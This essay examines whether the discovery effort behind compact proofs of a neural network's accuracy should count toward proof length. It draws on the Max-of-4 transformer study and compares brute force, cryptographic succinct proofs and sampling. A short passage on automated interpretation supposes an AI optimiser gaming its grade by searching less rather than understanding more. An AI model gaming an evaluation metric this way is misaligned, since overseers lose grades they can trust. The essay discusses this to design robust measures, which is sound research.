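# Should the human work of finding a compact proof about a neural network count toward its cost?

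## What is a compact proof about a neural network, and how is its length counted?

A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about how well a particular trained neural network performs, and checking it takes less computation than running the network on every possible input. A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, called weights. People usually estimate a network's performance by testing it on a sample of inputs, which doesn't show how it behaves on the rest. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact figure, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input. A compact proof provides certainty with less computation, but its guarantee is usually less precise. For example, it might establish that a network is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs when the true figure is 99.9 per cent.

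The approach in this form comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which measures a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. This measure excludes the work of studying the network and devising the argument, which matters when judging whether a compact proof really takes less work than brute force.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks by studying the weights and working out, in terms a person can follow, which algorithm they carry out. Training doesn't provide this description, and two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can have quite different weights. Researchers often test an interpretation by ablation. They overwrite the parts of the network that the interpretation treats as unimportant, for instance with zeros, and check whether performance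 holds up. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a stricter version of this test, a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt performance most. If the answer is still correct under those conditions, the real network's answer is correct too.

### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Write M for the network, t for an input, l for the correct label, D for a probability distribution over labelled inputs and f for a function that scores the network's answer. The theorem then has the form

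s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b,

where E is the average over D. In words, the network's expected score s̄ is at least b. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D makes all inputs equally likely, then s̄ is the network's accuracy and b is a floor under it. Most earlier work on formally verifying networks proved something more local, for example that small changes to a given input leave the output alone. This theorem covers a whole distribution of inputs for one fixed set of weights.

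The paper's proof has two parts. The checker is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The validity argument, Q, is a mathematical proof that for every network M′ of the given architecture, C(M′) is a lower bound on the expected score of M′. Running the checker on the actual network M gives the bound b = C(M), and the complete proof consists of Q and a step-by-step record, or trace, of that run. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), the paper's lead author said that the checker is a function in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and that the validity argument is done with pen and paper for now. One could write both in a proof assistant, which is software that verifies mathematical arguments mechanically.

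Since Q holds for any weights, a mistaken interpretation cannot make the theorem false. If someone gives the checker a network that doesn't fit the interpretation, it returns a low number, perhaps zero, which is still a true lower bound. Researchers use what they learn about a particular network to design a checker that returns a high number for it.

The brute-force proof has the same two parts. Its checker runs the network on every possible input and returns the share of right answers. Its validity argument takes one line, because that share is the accuracy by definition. A checker that uses less compute needs a validity argument with nontrivial mathematics, which somebody has to find.

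Gross and colleagues count only the trace of C as the length of a proof. They leave out Q because the weights alone take up much more room than any reasonable Q. This seems a little generous for the paper's toy networks, since their dimensions add up to 8,320 weights and a fully formalised Q could well be longer. But the traces run to millions of operations, so adding Q would probably change little, and one Q serves every network of the same architecture. Even a count that included the text of Q would leave out the hours someone spent finding it.

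Proof length is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on decimal numbers. The researchers' slides for the NeurIPS conference, also titled *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), equate the length of a proof with the number of operations its computation takes. Strictly, this works only for proof systems in which checking time grows in proportion to length. For other systems, the researchers would count the steps of the check. They get the counts by running their code on dummy arrays that record only their shapes and add up the operations.

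Some of the checkers use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size. Gross and colleagues count the computation needed to verify that a proposed decomposition is correct, but not the computation needed to find it, just as they don't count the human work of finding the proof.

Nobody has yet machine-checked these proofs from end to end. The paper prints the validity arguments but leaves the traces implicit. Q is also stated for exact real numbers, while the code rounds. Closing that gap would take two further error bounds. Gross and colleagues think existing methods can supply them, but leave this to future work.

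### The Max-of-4 experiment

Any verification project takes a lot of work, whatever its size, so the team picked the simplest setting in which the question still made sense. The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the network must return the largest. There are 64^4 such sequences, about 16.8 million. Four is the longest length for which the team could feasibly run the brute-force proof, which Gross told Filan takes about a minute to a minute and a half.

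The networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced to one layer with one attention head. The head gathers information from the different positions of the input. It gives each position a score, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one (a step called softmax), and takes a weighted average of what the positions contribute. The only other component is a direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output. The team trained 151 of these networks, differing only in their random seed, on 384,000 random sequences each, less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs is 0.9992.

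The trained networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. When a number goes up by one, its attention score rises by about 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight by roughly 3.4. In a sequence that contains both 40 and 39, the 40 therefore gets about 3.4 times the weight of the 39, while a 30 gets almost none. The scores hardly depend on the order of the sequence. When the team deleted the position-dependent part, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only around 0.01 per cent of sequences consist entirely of those. The researchers worked this out on a single network and then confirmed it with summary statistics on all 151.

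This knowledge lets a checker handle many inputs as one case. In the sequence 5, 17, 40, 23, the 5 and the 17 are distractors that might pull the weighted average away from 40. A mixture of distractors should pull it no further than the worst of them repeated, so testing sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 23 and 17, 17, 40, 23 should be enough. Gross and colleagues call a sequence "pure" if it contains the maximum, the last number and at most one other value. If the network passes on all the relevant pure sequences in the least favourable order, it passes on every mixed sequence that they cover.

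Proving this takes more care than the intuition suggests. The crudest version of the argument allows all the attention to fall on the worst number in the sequence. This yields a bound of 0 per cent, because a network that ignores the maximum will get it wrong. The validity argument therefore has to account for how far the attention weights can shift when one number replaces another, using a chain of lemmas about softmax.

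The result is the "cubic" proof, whose number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size v (here 64). Its total cost is of order v^3·k^2 for sequences of length k. Brute force has a cost of order v^(k+1)·k·d, where d is the width of the network (here 32). Because the sequences here contain only four numbers, having fewer cases accounts for a modest part of the reduction. Most of it comes from multiplying out the weight matrices once and looking up the results, instead of running the whole network for every case as brute force does. Gross told Filan that this step needs only one insight about the network, which is that it gets the right answer by attending to a single number. Everything else is treated as an error term.

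A sub-cubic proof cannot loop over triples of numbers, so the checker has to rely much more on the interpretation. Attention rises with the size of the number and barely depends on the last number in the sequence, so the checker can group all distractors that lie a fixed gap below the maximum and assume the worst case among them. It also bounds parts of the computation separately, which makes the overall bound less precise. Suppose the checker needs a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately avoids going through all triples, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, which no actual input can produce. The sum is then a valid bound but lower than necessary. The "mean+diff trick", as the team calls it, partly fixes this when g varies a lot with y and only a little with z. The checker moves the average of g over z into the first term and minimises only the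 small remainder separately. By using such techniques in some places and not others, the team produced 100 sub-cubic strategies, or 102 including the cubic and brute-force proofs.

### What the proofs cost and how much they establish

Bound tightness is the proved bound divided by the true accuracy, b/s̄, so a tightness of 1 means the bound equals the true accuracy. These are the main results from the final version of the paper, averaged over the 151 networks. Tightness is calculated from those averages.

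| Proof | Cases the checker goes through | FLOPs | Proved accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | every sequence | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 1 |
| Cubic | triples of numbers | 2^25 | 0.9531 | about 0.95 |
| Best sub-cubic row | pairs of numbers | about 2^21 | 0.702 | about 0.70 |

On these figures, the cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The next step down, a sub-cubic proof, is only another sixteen times shorter, and the accuracy it proves is a further twenty-five points lower. Other sub-cubic strategies of about the same length do far worse, and a few prove an accuracy of only a few millionths, which is practically useless.

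Different figures have been in circulation since June 2024, putting brute force at 2^40 FLOPs, the cubic bound at 0.9845 and the best sub-cubic bound at 0.832. The paper's public history lists fourteen versions between June and December 2024. The circulating bounds are "normalized", meaning divided by true accuracy, but dividing 0.9531 by 0.9992 does not give 0.9845, so the bounds themselves must have changed between versions. The change in the brute-force count is harder to interpret. The higher count fits the paper's count of 2^54 for sequences of five numbers, since one more number multiplies the inputs by 64. But the lower count fits a rough estimate from the size of the weight matrices, which gives about 2^16 operations for one ordinary run of the network and therefore 2^40 for all 2^24 sequences. The two counts probably reflect different ways of counting the operations in a run. The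 proofs rank in the same order either way, but brute force could take closer to thirty thousand times as many operations as the cubic proof than four million times as many.

The shorter proofs give much weaker bounds because the interpretation is a simplification, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the simplification leaves out. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one dominant component accounts for nearly all of it. The remainder looks like noise and hardly affects what the network does. But to show that the remainder is small without multiplying out the matrices, a checker must assume that the small errors in each matrix could line up and reinforce one another. In an example from the conference slides, the largest difference within a row of the remainder is about 1.8, but the bounding method that takes the least computation gives about 97. Gross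 and colleagues consider this compounding of structureless noise the main obstacle to extending the method.

Even a loose bound looks good next to what the same computation would buy without any understanding of the network. Imagine a checker that runs the network on some of the inputs and assumes that it fails on all the rest. With half the inputs it can prove an accuracy of at most one half, and with a tenth of them at most one tenth. As Gross described it to Filan, the bound climbs in a straight line as the computation grows, until it reaches the true accuracy and stops. The fastest climb comes from picking only inputs on which the network is right. (Someone has to know beforehand which ones those are, and the count does not charge for that knowledge either, though with networks this accurate it makes almost no difference.)

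The cubic proof is far more efficient than brute force. It uses about 2^25 FLOPs to prove an accuracy of 95 per cent. If brute force takes 2^47 FLOPs, 2^25 FLOPs are enough to run the network on only four of the 16.8 million sequences. If brute force takes 2^40 FLOPs, the lower count, they are enough for 512 sequences, which would prove an accuracy of about 0.003 per cent. A sub-cubic bound of 0.702 is weak for a network that is almost always right, but proving the same bound by running the network would take about 70 per cent of the full brute-force computation.

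### Discovery, checking and adaptation

All of these comparisons concern the checking cost, which is the computation needed to run the checker once on one network. Verifying all 151 networks takes 151 runs. The FLOP column counts only this computation, and Gross told Filan that by compact proofs he means "proofs that are quick to check, not proofs that are easy to find".

The discovery cost is all the human work and computation that goes into finding the interpretation, the checker and the validity argument, including failed attempts. For Max-of-4, it covers analyzing a single network by hand, proving the lemmas about softmax and developing the 102 strategies. The team did most of this work before the first checker produced a useful number, and running the finished checker on another network does not add to the discovery cost.

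The adaptation cost, which is the extra work of making an existing proof strategy fit a new network or task, lies between the two. It was close to zero across the 151 seeds because the checker accepts any weights of the right shape and the networks had all learned much the same algorithm. If some had learned a different algorithm, the checker would still have returned a valid bound, but probably a poor one, and improving it would have required studying those networks. A network with additional kinds of layers would need at least a partly new checker and a new argument that the checker's output is a true bound.

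## Does a measure of understanding need to charge for discovery?

Whether to count the work of discovery depends on what proof length is used for. Someone who needs a guarantee about a network might use it to choose between a compact proof and brute force, and would want to know the total work each requires. Proof length can also help grade an interpretation. If only people who understand a network can produce a short proof with a tight bound, then length and tightness together measure how good their interpretation is. When Filan asked which of these the project was about, Gross said that it had started as an attempt to get proofs and then "sort of morphed" into a way of grading interpretations, because proofs about networks are so hard to get. The argument for ignoring discovery is strongest when proof length is used as a grade.

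### How proof length works as a grade

Gross and colleagues describe their approach as a metric for the quality of mechanistic understanding, and claim that the difficulties in proving things about networks are difficulties in understanding them. Gross put this more strongly to Filan, saying that finding proofs of a reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete". The term is a play on complexity theory and means roughly that nobody can find such a proof without understanding the network.

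Some of the evidence comes from a separate measure, unexplained dimensionality, which counts the values that a proof has to enumerate because the interpretation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 output scores to each of 16.8 million sequences, leaving about 2^30 values unexplained. The cubic proof leaves 2^14, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2^12 or 2^13. So the proofs that take less computation to check also leave less unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and it shouldn't count for more than that, because they designed both the proofs and the measure and worked on a single toy task.

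Gross also gave Filan an example from a later project, on networks that do modular addition (the kind of addition used on a clock face). Whenever Gross got stuck shortening a proof, the obstacle was something the researchers had mistakenly thought they understood. These networks approximate an integral by adding up rectangles under a curve. The researchers know which rectangles a network uses but not why the errors cancel as well as they do, so their bounds are loose.

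A proof's length means little unless we also know how tight its bound is. The shortest proof is an empty one, which establishes that accuracy is at least zero. Across all the Max-of-4 strategies, the ones that use more understanding have looser bounds, because they also simplify more. Among proofs of the same kind, more understanding goes with tighter bounds. Many sub-cubic proofs replace the attention scores with their single dominant component, and Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for the networks in which that component dominates more. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the degree of dominance accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness. A fair comparison of grades is therefore between proofs of similar length, or between two proofs when one is both shorter and tighter.

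Counting discovery toward the cost would also leave the networks' ranking unchanged. All 151 share one interpretation and one set of strategies, so it would add the same amount to every score.

### The case for leaving discovery out

If the validity argument Q is correct and the checker ran as recorded, the bound holds no matter how anyone found the proof. In empirical work, the way a result was found often does matter. A researcher who tries 102 hypotheses on the same data and reports the best one has to correct for the other 101, because one of the 102 may well have fitted by luck. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and could report the best bound without any correction, because each bound is a theorem about every input in the distribution and so can't be the result of a lucky fit.

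An explanation also isn't any worse for having been hard to find. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts with two teams whose apparently valid explanations of the same model describe contradictory mechanisms. Knowing which team worked longer would not help anyone choose between the explanations. The paper draws on the philosophy of science for properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and compiles them into a rubric with fourteen entries. These include accuracy, simplicity, how much the explanation rules out, and whether someone could change its details without losing its predictions.

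None of the fourteen is about how hard the explanation was to find. The closest is fruitfulness, which means success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was devised. Scientists value it partly because it guards against explanations fitted to known data. A proof covers every input in its distribution, so this worry arises only when someone applies the interpretation outside that distribution.

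Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat compact proofs as a way of evaluating explanations from any source, and they rate the method well. It measures accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the computation needed to check the proof. They also expect that a useful bound will generally require a causal-mechanistic explanation, meaning one that follows a continuous chain of steps from cause to result. The full record of a network's computation, which brute force produces, is a valid explanation by their definition. They don't consider it a good one because, although accurate, it isn't simple. Their assessment of the method isn't fully independent, since Jaburi contributed the text of one of the proofs in the original paper. They also acknowledge that the field has no settled measure of simplicity. One could count the entities in an explanation, the bits needed to write it down, or the length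 of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, so using the computation needed to check a proof is a choice.

Gross also has automation in mind. Researchers who use a powerful optimiser to interpret networks need a target that it can't meet by cheating. In the interview with Filan, Gross gives the example of an OpenAI project in which one language model labelled the neurons of another. It is hard to know how far to trust such labels or how much they help. If the system had to produce a proof, people could grade its understanding by the proof's length and tightness. If the grade also included the effort of finding the proof, the same proof would get different grades depending on who found it, on what hardware and after how many failures, and a system could improve its grade by searching less instead of understanding more.

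Effort still matters for judging interpretability tools. A tool that finds equally good explanations in a tenth of the time is better, but people can judge its speed separately from how much understanding the explanations provide.

### Could a table of answers score well?

If a measure of understanding doesn't count the work of discovery, someone might do all the work there and leave almost nothing for the checker. Gross developed the approach with extreme cases roughly like this in mind. He pointed out to Filan that "the whole network" is a great explanation of the network under causal scrubbing, a kind of ablation test that fills in random values. Preferring explanations with fewer nodes doesn't help, because someone can propose a single node that runs the whole network. Compact proofs should be tested against extreme cases too.

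The crudest attempt is a table. Someone runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences beforehand, writes down its answers and supplies the table with the proof, so that the checker only has to count the right ones. This fails because Q has to hold for any weights. Given the same table and a network whose weights are all zero, the checker would return the same high accuracy for a network that is almost always wrong. To avoid this, it has to confirm that each entry is what the network really outputs, and without some insight into the network the only way to do that is to run it. The cost is then that of brute force plus the cost of reading the table. (A singular value decomposition, which the checker also gets for free, is different because multiplying it out once confirms it for every input.)

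A more devious way to cheat is to build the answer into the checker. The program compares the weights it receives with the 8,320 weights of one particular network. If they match, it returns that network's accuracy; otherwise, it returns zero. The result is a valid lower bound for every network, and the check takes a few thousand operations. But Q must still include a proof that the stored network has that accuracy, and without any insight that proof is the brute-force run again, so the complete proof is as long as before.

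The published count would miss this because it leaves out Q, on the ground that any reasonable Q is short. Gross and colleagues don't discuss the case, but it follows from their definitions that the count is reliable only if somebody makes sure Q stays short or counts it too. Under that condition, leaving discovery out of the count does no harm here, because the work that someone tried to hide in the discovery phase turns up again in the proof.

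### A short proof of a brute-force run

Cryptography offers a far better way to make a long computation quick to check. Someone can run brute force once and then issue a succinct proof of the run, a short string that lets anyone check, without repeating the run, that it gave the stated result.

In such proofs, the prover records every step of the computation and treats the record as values of a polynomial (a sum of powers of a variable, each with its own coefficient). The prover then works out the polynomial's value at many more points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so changing a single step in the record changes almost all of these additional values. If the degree is a million and there are a quintillion points to choose from, a randomly chosen point will fail to reveal the difference about once in a trillion tries. A spot check of an ordinary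 record, by contrast, would almost certainly miss one false step among trillions. The rules of the computation, such as "this value is the sum of those two", become equations between polynomials, which the verifier also tests at random points.

This is called a probabilistically checkable proof. Its table is longer than the original computation, so the prover can't send all of it and still keep the proof short. Joe Kilian, in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (1992), showed how to avoid this with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a large file. The prover sends the fingerprint first and then reveals only the entries that the verifier asks for. If the prover changed the table after seeing the requests, the fingerprint would no longer match. In *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), Silvio Micali removed the back-and-forth by letting the hash determine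 which entries the prover has to reveal, so the whole proof fits into one short string that anyone can check.

The work needed to check a computation grows roughly as a power of the logarithm of its length. Brute force on Max-of-4 takes 2^40 or 2^47 operations, depending on how one counts. The second figure is 128 times the first, but the base-2 logarithm rises only from 40 to 47. Checking also requires reading the weights or a trusted fingerprint of them.

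Systems of this kind already exist for neural networks. *zkCNN* (2021), by Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang, lets the owner of an image classifier prove its accuracy on a public dataset without revealing the weights. A set of test images covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs, but Max-of-4 has few enough possible inputs that the dataset could include all of them.

This is a problem for a grade that ignores discovery. The bound is exact, so its tightness is 1, and the check is short even for networks that nobody has managed to interpret. But nobody has explained how the network works. The unexplained dimensionality is still 2^30, because the prover treated the network as a black box.

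The case also undermines Gross's answer to Filan, who worried about reading a machine-made proof and understanding no more than before. Gross replied that a compact enough proof at least gives some assurance that an explanation exists, and that the remaining problem is to translate between "the language of math" and the language of the reader's brain. A succinct proof of a brute-force run gives no such assurance, because anyone can make one for any network on which brute force is feasible, including a network with random weights and no structure to find.

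A similar objection applies to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's assessment. In their terms, brute force gives a valid explanation that isn't simple. A succinct proof makes that explanation easy to check but no simpler, so the amount of computation needed to check it no longer indicates how simple it is. Neither they nor Gross and colleagues discuss this objection, which is an inference from how both papers define the score.

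### The reply from certainty

There is a good reply as long as the standard is certainty. Gross and colleagues require proof systems to have a checking time that grows in proportion to proof length. This rule doesn't mention cryptographic proofs, and by itself it implies little about them. For systems that break the rule, Gross and colleagues would count the steps of the check, and someone could count a succinct proof the same way.

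The obstacle is Q, which would have to prove that the checker returns a true lower bound for every network and every string anyone might supply. That statement is false for a checker that accepts succinct proofs, because some strings pass the check for a false claim. The method is safe only because those strings are extremely hard to find. At most, someone could show that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power will find a string that makes the checker return too high a number, and even this depends on unproved assumptions about hash functions.

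Requiring certainty also rules out the longer, purely probabilistic version. A verifier who looks at only a few random entries will sometimes be fooled. Removing that risk means going through every possible random choice, which takes at least as much work as the run itself.

There is a principled reason to exclude succinct cryptographic proofs. An ordinary proof is valid however it was found, which is the main reason for not counting the work of finding it. That reason doesn't apply to a cryptographic proof, because it is convincing only if nobody has spent an astronomical amount of computation searching for a false one that passes verification. Its credibility therefore depends on how it could have been found.

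### What happens when some error is allowed

But the researchers don't want to insist on certainty forever. Their shorter proofs are so weak because they assume the worst case about structureless noise, and Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might relax this to "typical-case heuristic guarantees". Filan proposed a more specific method, in which a checker could compute a random selection of the entries in a large matrix product and, if they are all small, conclude that the others probably are too. Gross called this "a great approach" and was looking for someone to work on it with.

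If a small chance of error is acceptable, a checker with no insight into the network can sample, without any cryptography. At the lower of the two counts for brute force, the 2^25 FLOPs of the cubic proof are enough to run the network on 512 sequences. Suppose someone picks them at random and the network gets them all right, which happens about two times in three at an accuracy of 0.9992. If the accuracy were below 97.3 per cent, the chance of 512 right answers in a row would be less than one in a million. With the same computation as the cubic proof and no understanding, sampling therefore supports a better bound than the proof's 95.3 per cent, at a one-in-a-million risk of error. At the higher count, 2^25 FLOPs are enough for only four sequences, too few to support a useful bound. But running 512 sequences would still take only about 2^32 FLOPs, some thirty thousand times less than brute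 force.

This raises the baseline that an interpretation has to beat. With sampling, the bound of a checker without insight gets close to the true accuracy after a few hundred runs instead of rising linearly, which leaves an interpretation much less room to improve on it.

A succinct proof goes further and gives the exact figure. Part of its risk comes from the random choice of where to look, as in Filan's proposal, so a rule that allows one needs another reason to forbid the other. Unproved cryptographic assumptions do not provide that reason, because some interactive versions, in which the checker questions the prover, do not need them and work well for highly parallel computations like brute force.

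The history of a proof also starts to matter again. If a team tries 102 randomised strategies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error, and reports the best bound, the chance that this bound is false could be as high as 102 in a million. A fresh random check of the chosen strategy would fix this, but no one would see the need for it without knowing about the other 101.

Gross also gave Filan a reason to be wary of weakening proofs, though for a different purpose. A proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also rules out attackers running arbitrary code in the browser, because such code could print things. Showing that unrequested printing is very rare doesn't rule out such attacks. Much of what a proof establishes beyond its literal statement depends on there being no exceptions.

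Gross's own sketch of a probabilistic score would not keep out uninformative proofs if an explanation only had to match the network's final answers. The score, which resembles causal scrubbing, counts the computation needed to establish that an explanation matches the network, plus the computation needed to work out what the explanation predicts. The explanation "the network computes the maximum" needs little of either. Working out its prediction takes three comparisons per sequence, and a succinct proof can establish with little computation that it agrees with the network on 99.9 per cent of inputs. Yet Gross used this explanation in the interview as an example of a bad one, because it describes what the network does but not how.

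A stricter score would also require a match at the intermediate steps, such as the attention scores and the copying. Someone could certify those steps with succinct proofs, but would first need an interpretation that says what the steps are. The grade would then depend on the size of the stated explanation and the closeness of the match, and no longer on how much compute it takes to verify the match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's causal-mechanistic requirement would have much the same effect if graders applied it directly to the explanation instead of inferring from a good bound that it was met.

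Another possibility is to restrict where randomness may enter. Gross has suggested to Filan that one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and use probabilistic estimates only for the parts that resist proof and look random. This rule would prevent anyone from just sampling the network's final answers. However, someone would have to decide which parts count as structureless, and optimising for a high score would tend to put as many parts as possible in that category. Unexplained dimensionality has a similar weakness, because it stays at 2^30 for both sampling and succinct proofs, as it should, only if someone correctly sorts the parts of each proof into black boxes and explained components.

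Counting the work of discovery is the wrong remedy, even though it would also rule out the succinct proof, since someone has to carry out the brute-force run before issuing one. It would not rule out sampling, which takes almost no effort to devise. And on Max-of-4, where brute force takes about a minute and a half, counting the researchers' hours would give every interpretation in the paper a worse score than no interpretation.

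## When does the cost of discovery change the comparison with brute force?

When the goal is to choose a verification method rather than grade an interpretation, the work of discovery counts toward the cost, because nobody can check a compact proof until somebody has found it. Whether that work changes the choice depends mostly on how much computation brute force would take and how many networks the same proof strategy works for.

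### The break-even condition

Let D now stand for the discovery cost, A for the adaptation cost per network, V for the cost of checking one network, B for the cost of brute force on one network and N for the number of networks. All the costs have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. Compact proofs are cheaper when

D + N(A + V) < N·B.

Subtracting N(A + V) from both sides and dividing by the saving per network gives

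N > D / (B − A − V).

Reusing a proof across networks can make up for the work of discovering it (D) only if brute force on each network (B) takes more work than adapting and checking the proof (A + V). If brute force takes less, each additional network widens the gap, and no number of networks can make up for D. For a single network, the proof takes less total work than brute force when D < B − A − V.

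D, the work of discovery, matters only to people who have not yet done it. Gross and colleagues have published their code for Max-of-K, the task of finding the largest of K numbers, so anyone with another Max-of-K network can ignore D and compare A + V with B. D and the chance of failure were both relevant to the team's decision before it started. If half of such projects succeed, finding a working strategy takes 2D on average.

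### How long must the sequence be?

We can estimate the price of computation from the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies rent by the hour for AI work. Akash Network, a marketplace for cloud computing, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for September 2026 and cites a median near $3.39. If the chip sustains 5 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOPs) a second, about half its peak speed at 16-bit precision, one dollar buys roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOPs at the median price.

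Suppose, for illustration, that discovery took two person-years of labour at $200,000 each, so that D is $400,000. This should cover the cubic proof but not the hundred sub-cubic strategies, which someone who only wanted a guarantee wouldn't need. Computing adds little, since Gross and colleagues put all their experiments at under 1,000 CPU-hours, which would be less than $3,400 even at the H100 price. At 5 × 10^17 FLOPs per dollar, D is worth 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, or about 2^77.4.

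The published counts for brute force are 2^47 FLOPs for four numbers, 2^54 for five, 2^86 for ten and 2^148 for twenty. Between five and ten, each added number multiplies the work by about 84 (2^6.4). Most of this factor comes from the 64 possible values of the new number, and the rest from each run taking longer. The rows below for seven, eight and nine numbers are interpolated at that rate.

| Numbers in the sequence | Brute force, FLOPs | Price for one network | Price for 151 networks |
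|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | $0.0003 | $0.04 |
| 5 | 2^54 | $0.04 | $5 |
| 7 | 2^66.8 | $260 | $39,000 |
| 8 | 2^73.2 | $22,000 | $3.3 million |
| 9 | 2^79.6 | $1.8 million | $280 million |
| 10 | 2^86 | $155 million | $23 billion |
| 20 | 2^148 | $7 × 10^26 | $1 × 10^29 |

Both A and V are negligible here. The cubic proof takes 2^29 FLOPs even for twenty numbers, which costs less than a millionth of a cent, and the same checker accepts every network of the right shape. The condition therefore reduces to D < N·B. With D at $400,000, one network breaks even between eight and nine numbers, and 151 networks break even between seven and eight. As a formula, the break-even length is

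5 + (77.4 − log₂N − 54) / 6.4,

which gives 8.7 for one network and 7.5 for 151. On four numbers, the task the team actually studied, the same $400,000 would have replaced about four cents' worth of brute force.

The guess about labour has little effect on the break-even length. If D were ten times larger, the length would rise by log₂(10)/6.4, or about half a number. Compute prices matter about as little. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 for a wider group of chips that includes the H100. The highest rate on Akash Network's list is eight times the lowest of these, but that gap shifts the break-even length by less than half a number. Using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about fifteen times more slowly, would lower the break-even length by about 0.6.

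How we measure the cost of brute force matters more. If the lower of the two counts for Max-of-4, which is based on the size of the weight matrices, were extended to longer sequences, one network would break even at a length of about ten. Using actual running time makes the break-even length shorter. Brute force takes a minute and a half on four numbers, which would cost about eight cents on a chip rented at the H100 price, some three hundred times the figure in the table. At that starting cost, one network breaks even between seven and eight numbers.

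A careful programmer could also make brute force much faster without learning anything about what the network does. The architecture alone lets them multiply out the weight matrices once and store what each number contributes to each possible answer, as the cubic proof does. Running the network on eleven numbers then takes about 1,400 operations, because each of the 64 answers needs only a weighted sum of eleven stored values. By this rough count, the break-even length for one network is between eleven and twelve numbers. D would have to be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands to move the break-even length that far from the original estimate.

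### Do the proofs still work on longer sequences?

The example assumes that a strategy developed on four numbers also works on eight or more. Gross and colleagues tested this on another 604 networks, 151 for each of four versions of the task. This table gives the average accuracies for each version, and its last two columns show the accuracy the proofs establish.

| Task | Estimated accuracy | Cubic proof, FLOPs | Cubic bound | Best sub-cubic row |
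|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 numbers from 0 to 63 | 0.9990 | 2^26 | 0.941 | 0.705 |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 63 | 0.9988 | 2^28 | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 10 numbers from 0 to 127 | 0.9972 | 2^31 | 0.882 | 0.622 |
| 20 numbers from 0 to 63 | 0.995 | 2^29 | 0.884 | 0.561 |

Going from five numbers to twenty multiplies the compute needed for brute force by 2^94 and for the cubic proof by eight. The cubic proof took under two minutes in the runs with five, ten and twenty numbers from 0 to 63. Two minutes on an H100 would cost about eleven cents, so V remains tiny even when calculated from running time instead of FLOPs. Gross told Filan that brute force on twenty numbers would take roughly as long as training GPT-4, but the paper's figure is far higher, about 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

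This is good evidence that one strategy can work for many networks, but all 755 networks, including the original 151, have the same simple architecture and perform versions of one task. The one insight behind the cubic proof also doesn't depend on sequence length. Even so, the bounds get weaker and vary more between networks as sequences get longer, with the standard deviation rising from 1.1 percentage points at five numbers to 4.0 at twenty.

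A proof of a weaker bound should be compared with running the network on fewer inputs. For a bound of 95 per cent, that means 95 per cent of the inputs, so B should be 5 per cent lower, which changes the break-even length by about a hundredth of a number. Even a bound of 70 per cent changes it by less than a tenth of a number, because the computation needed for brute force grows exponentially with length.

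The work of discovery can still settle the choice between a compact proof and brute force. Someone who needs a guarantee of 99 per cent can't use a proof that guarantees only 95 per cent, however little work it takes, and has to either search for a better proof or use brute force.

The methods can also work together. The cubic checker goes through cases, so it could list the sequences it fails to certify, which make up about 5 per cent of all sequences for Max-of-4. Running the network on just those sequences would give the exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the computation that brute force needs. Since a twentieth is about 2^−4.3, the same amount of computation would cover sequences about two-thirds of a number longer.

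The larger savings in these comparisons are hypothetical. Hardly anyone would spend $155 million to learn the exact accuracy of a toy network on ten numbers, so a proof doesn't save that amount. Without a proof, people would test the network on a sample.

### Random sampling as the alternative

Sampling needs no interpretation. Someone draws n inputs at random, runs the network on them and records the share of right answers, p̂. The risk is that the sample happens to be easier than average and p̂ comes out too high. Hoeffding's inequality limits that risk. If s̄ is the true accuracy, then for any margin ε above zero

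P(p̂ − s̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The proof is short. Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, so the sample's total exceeds its expected value by at least nε whenever p̂ is too high by at least ε. For any positive λ, the probability of such an excess is at most e^(−λnε) times the average value of e^(λ × excess). This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. Because the draws are independent, the average of e^(λ × excess) is a product of n factors, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most e^(λ²/8). The bound is therefore e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

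To find the sample size for a given risk δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

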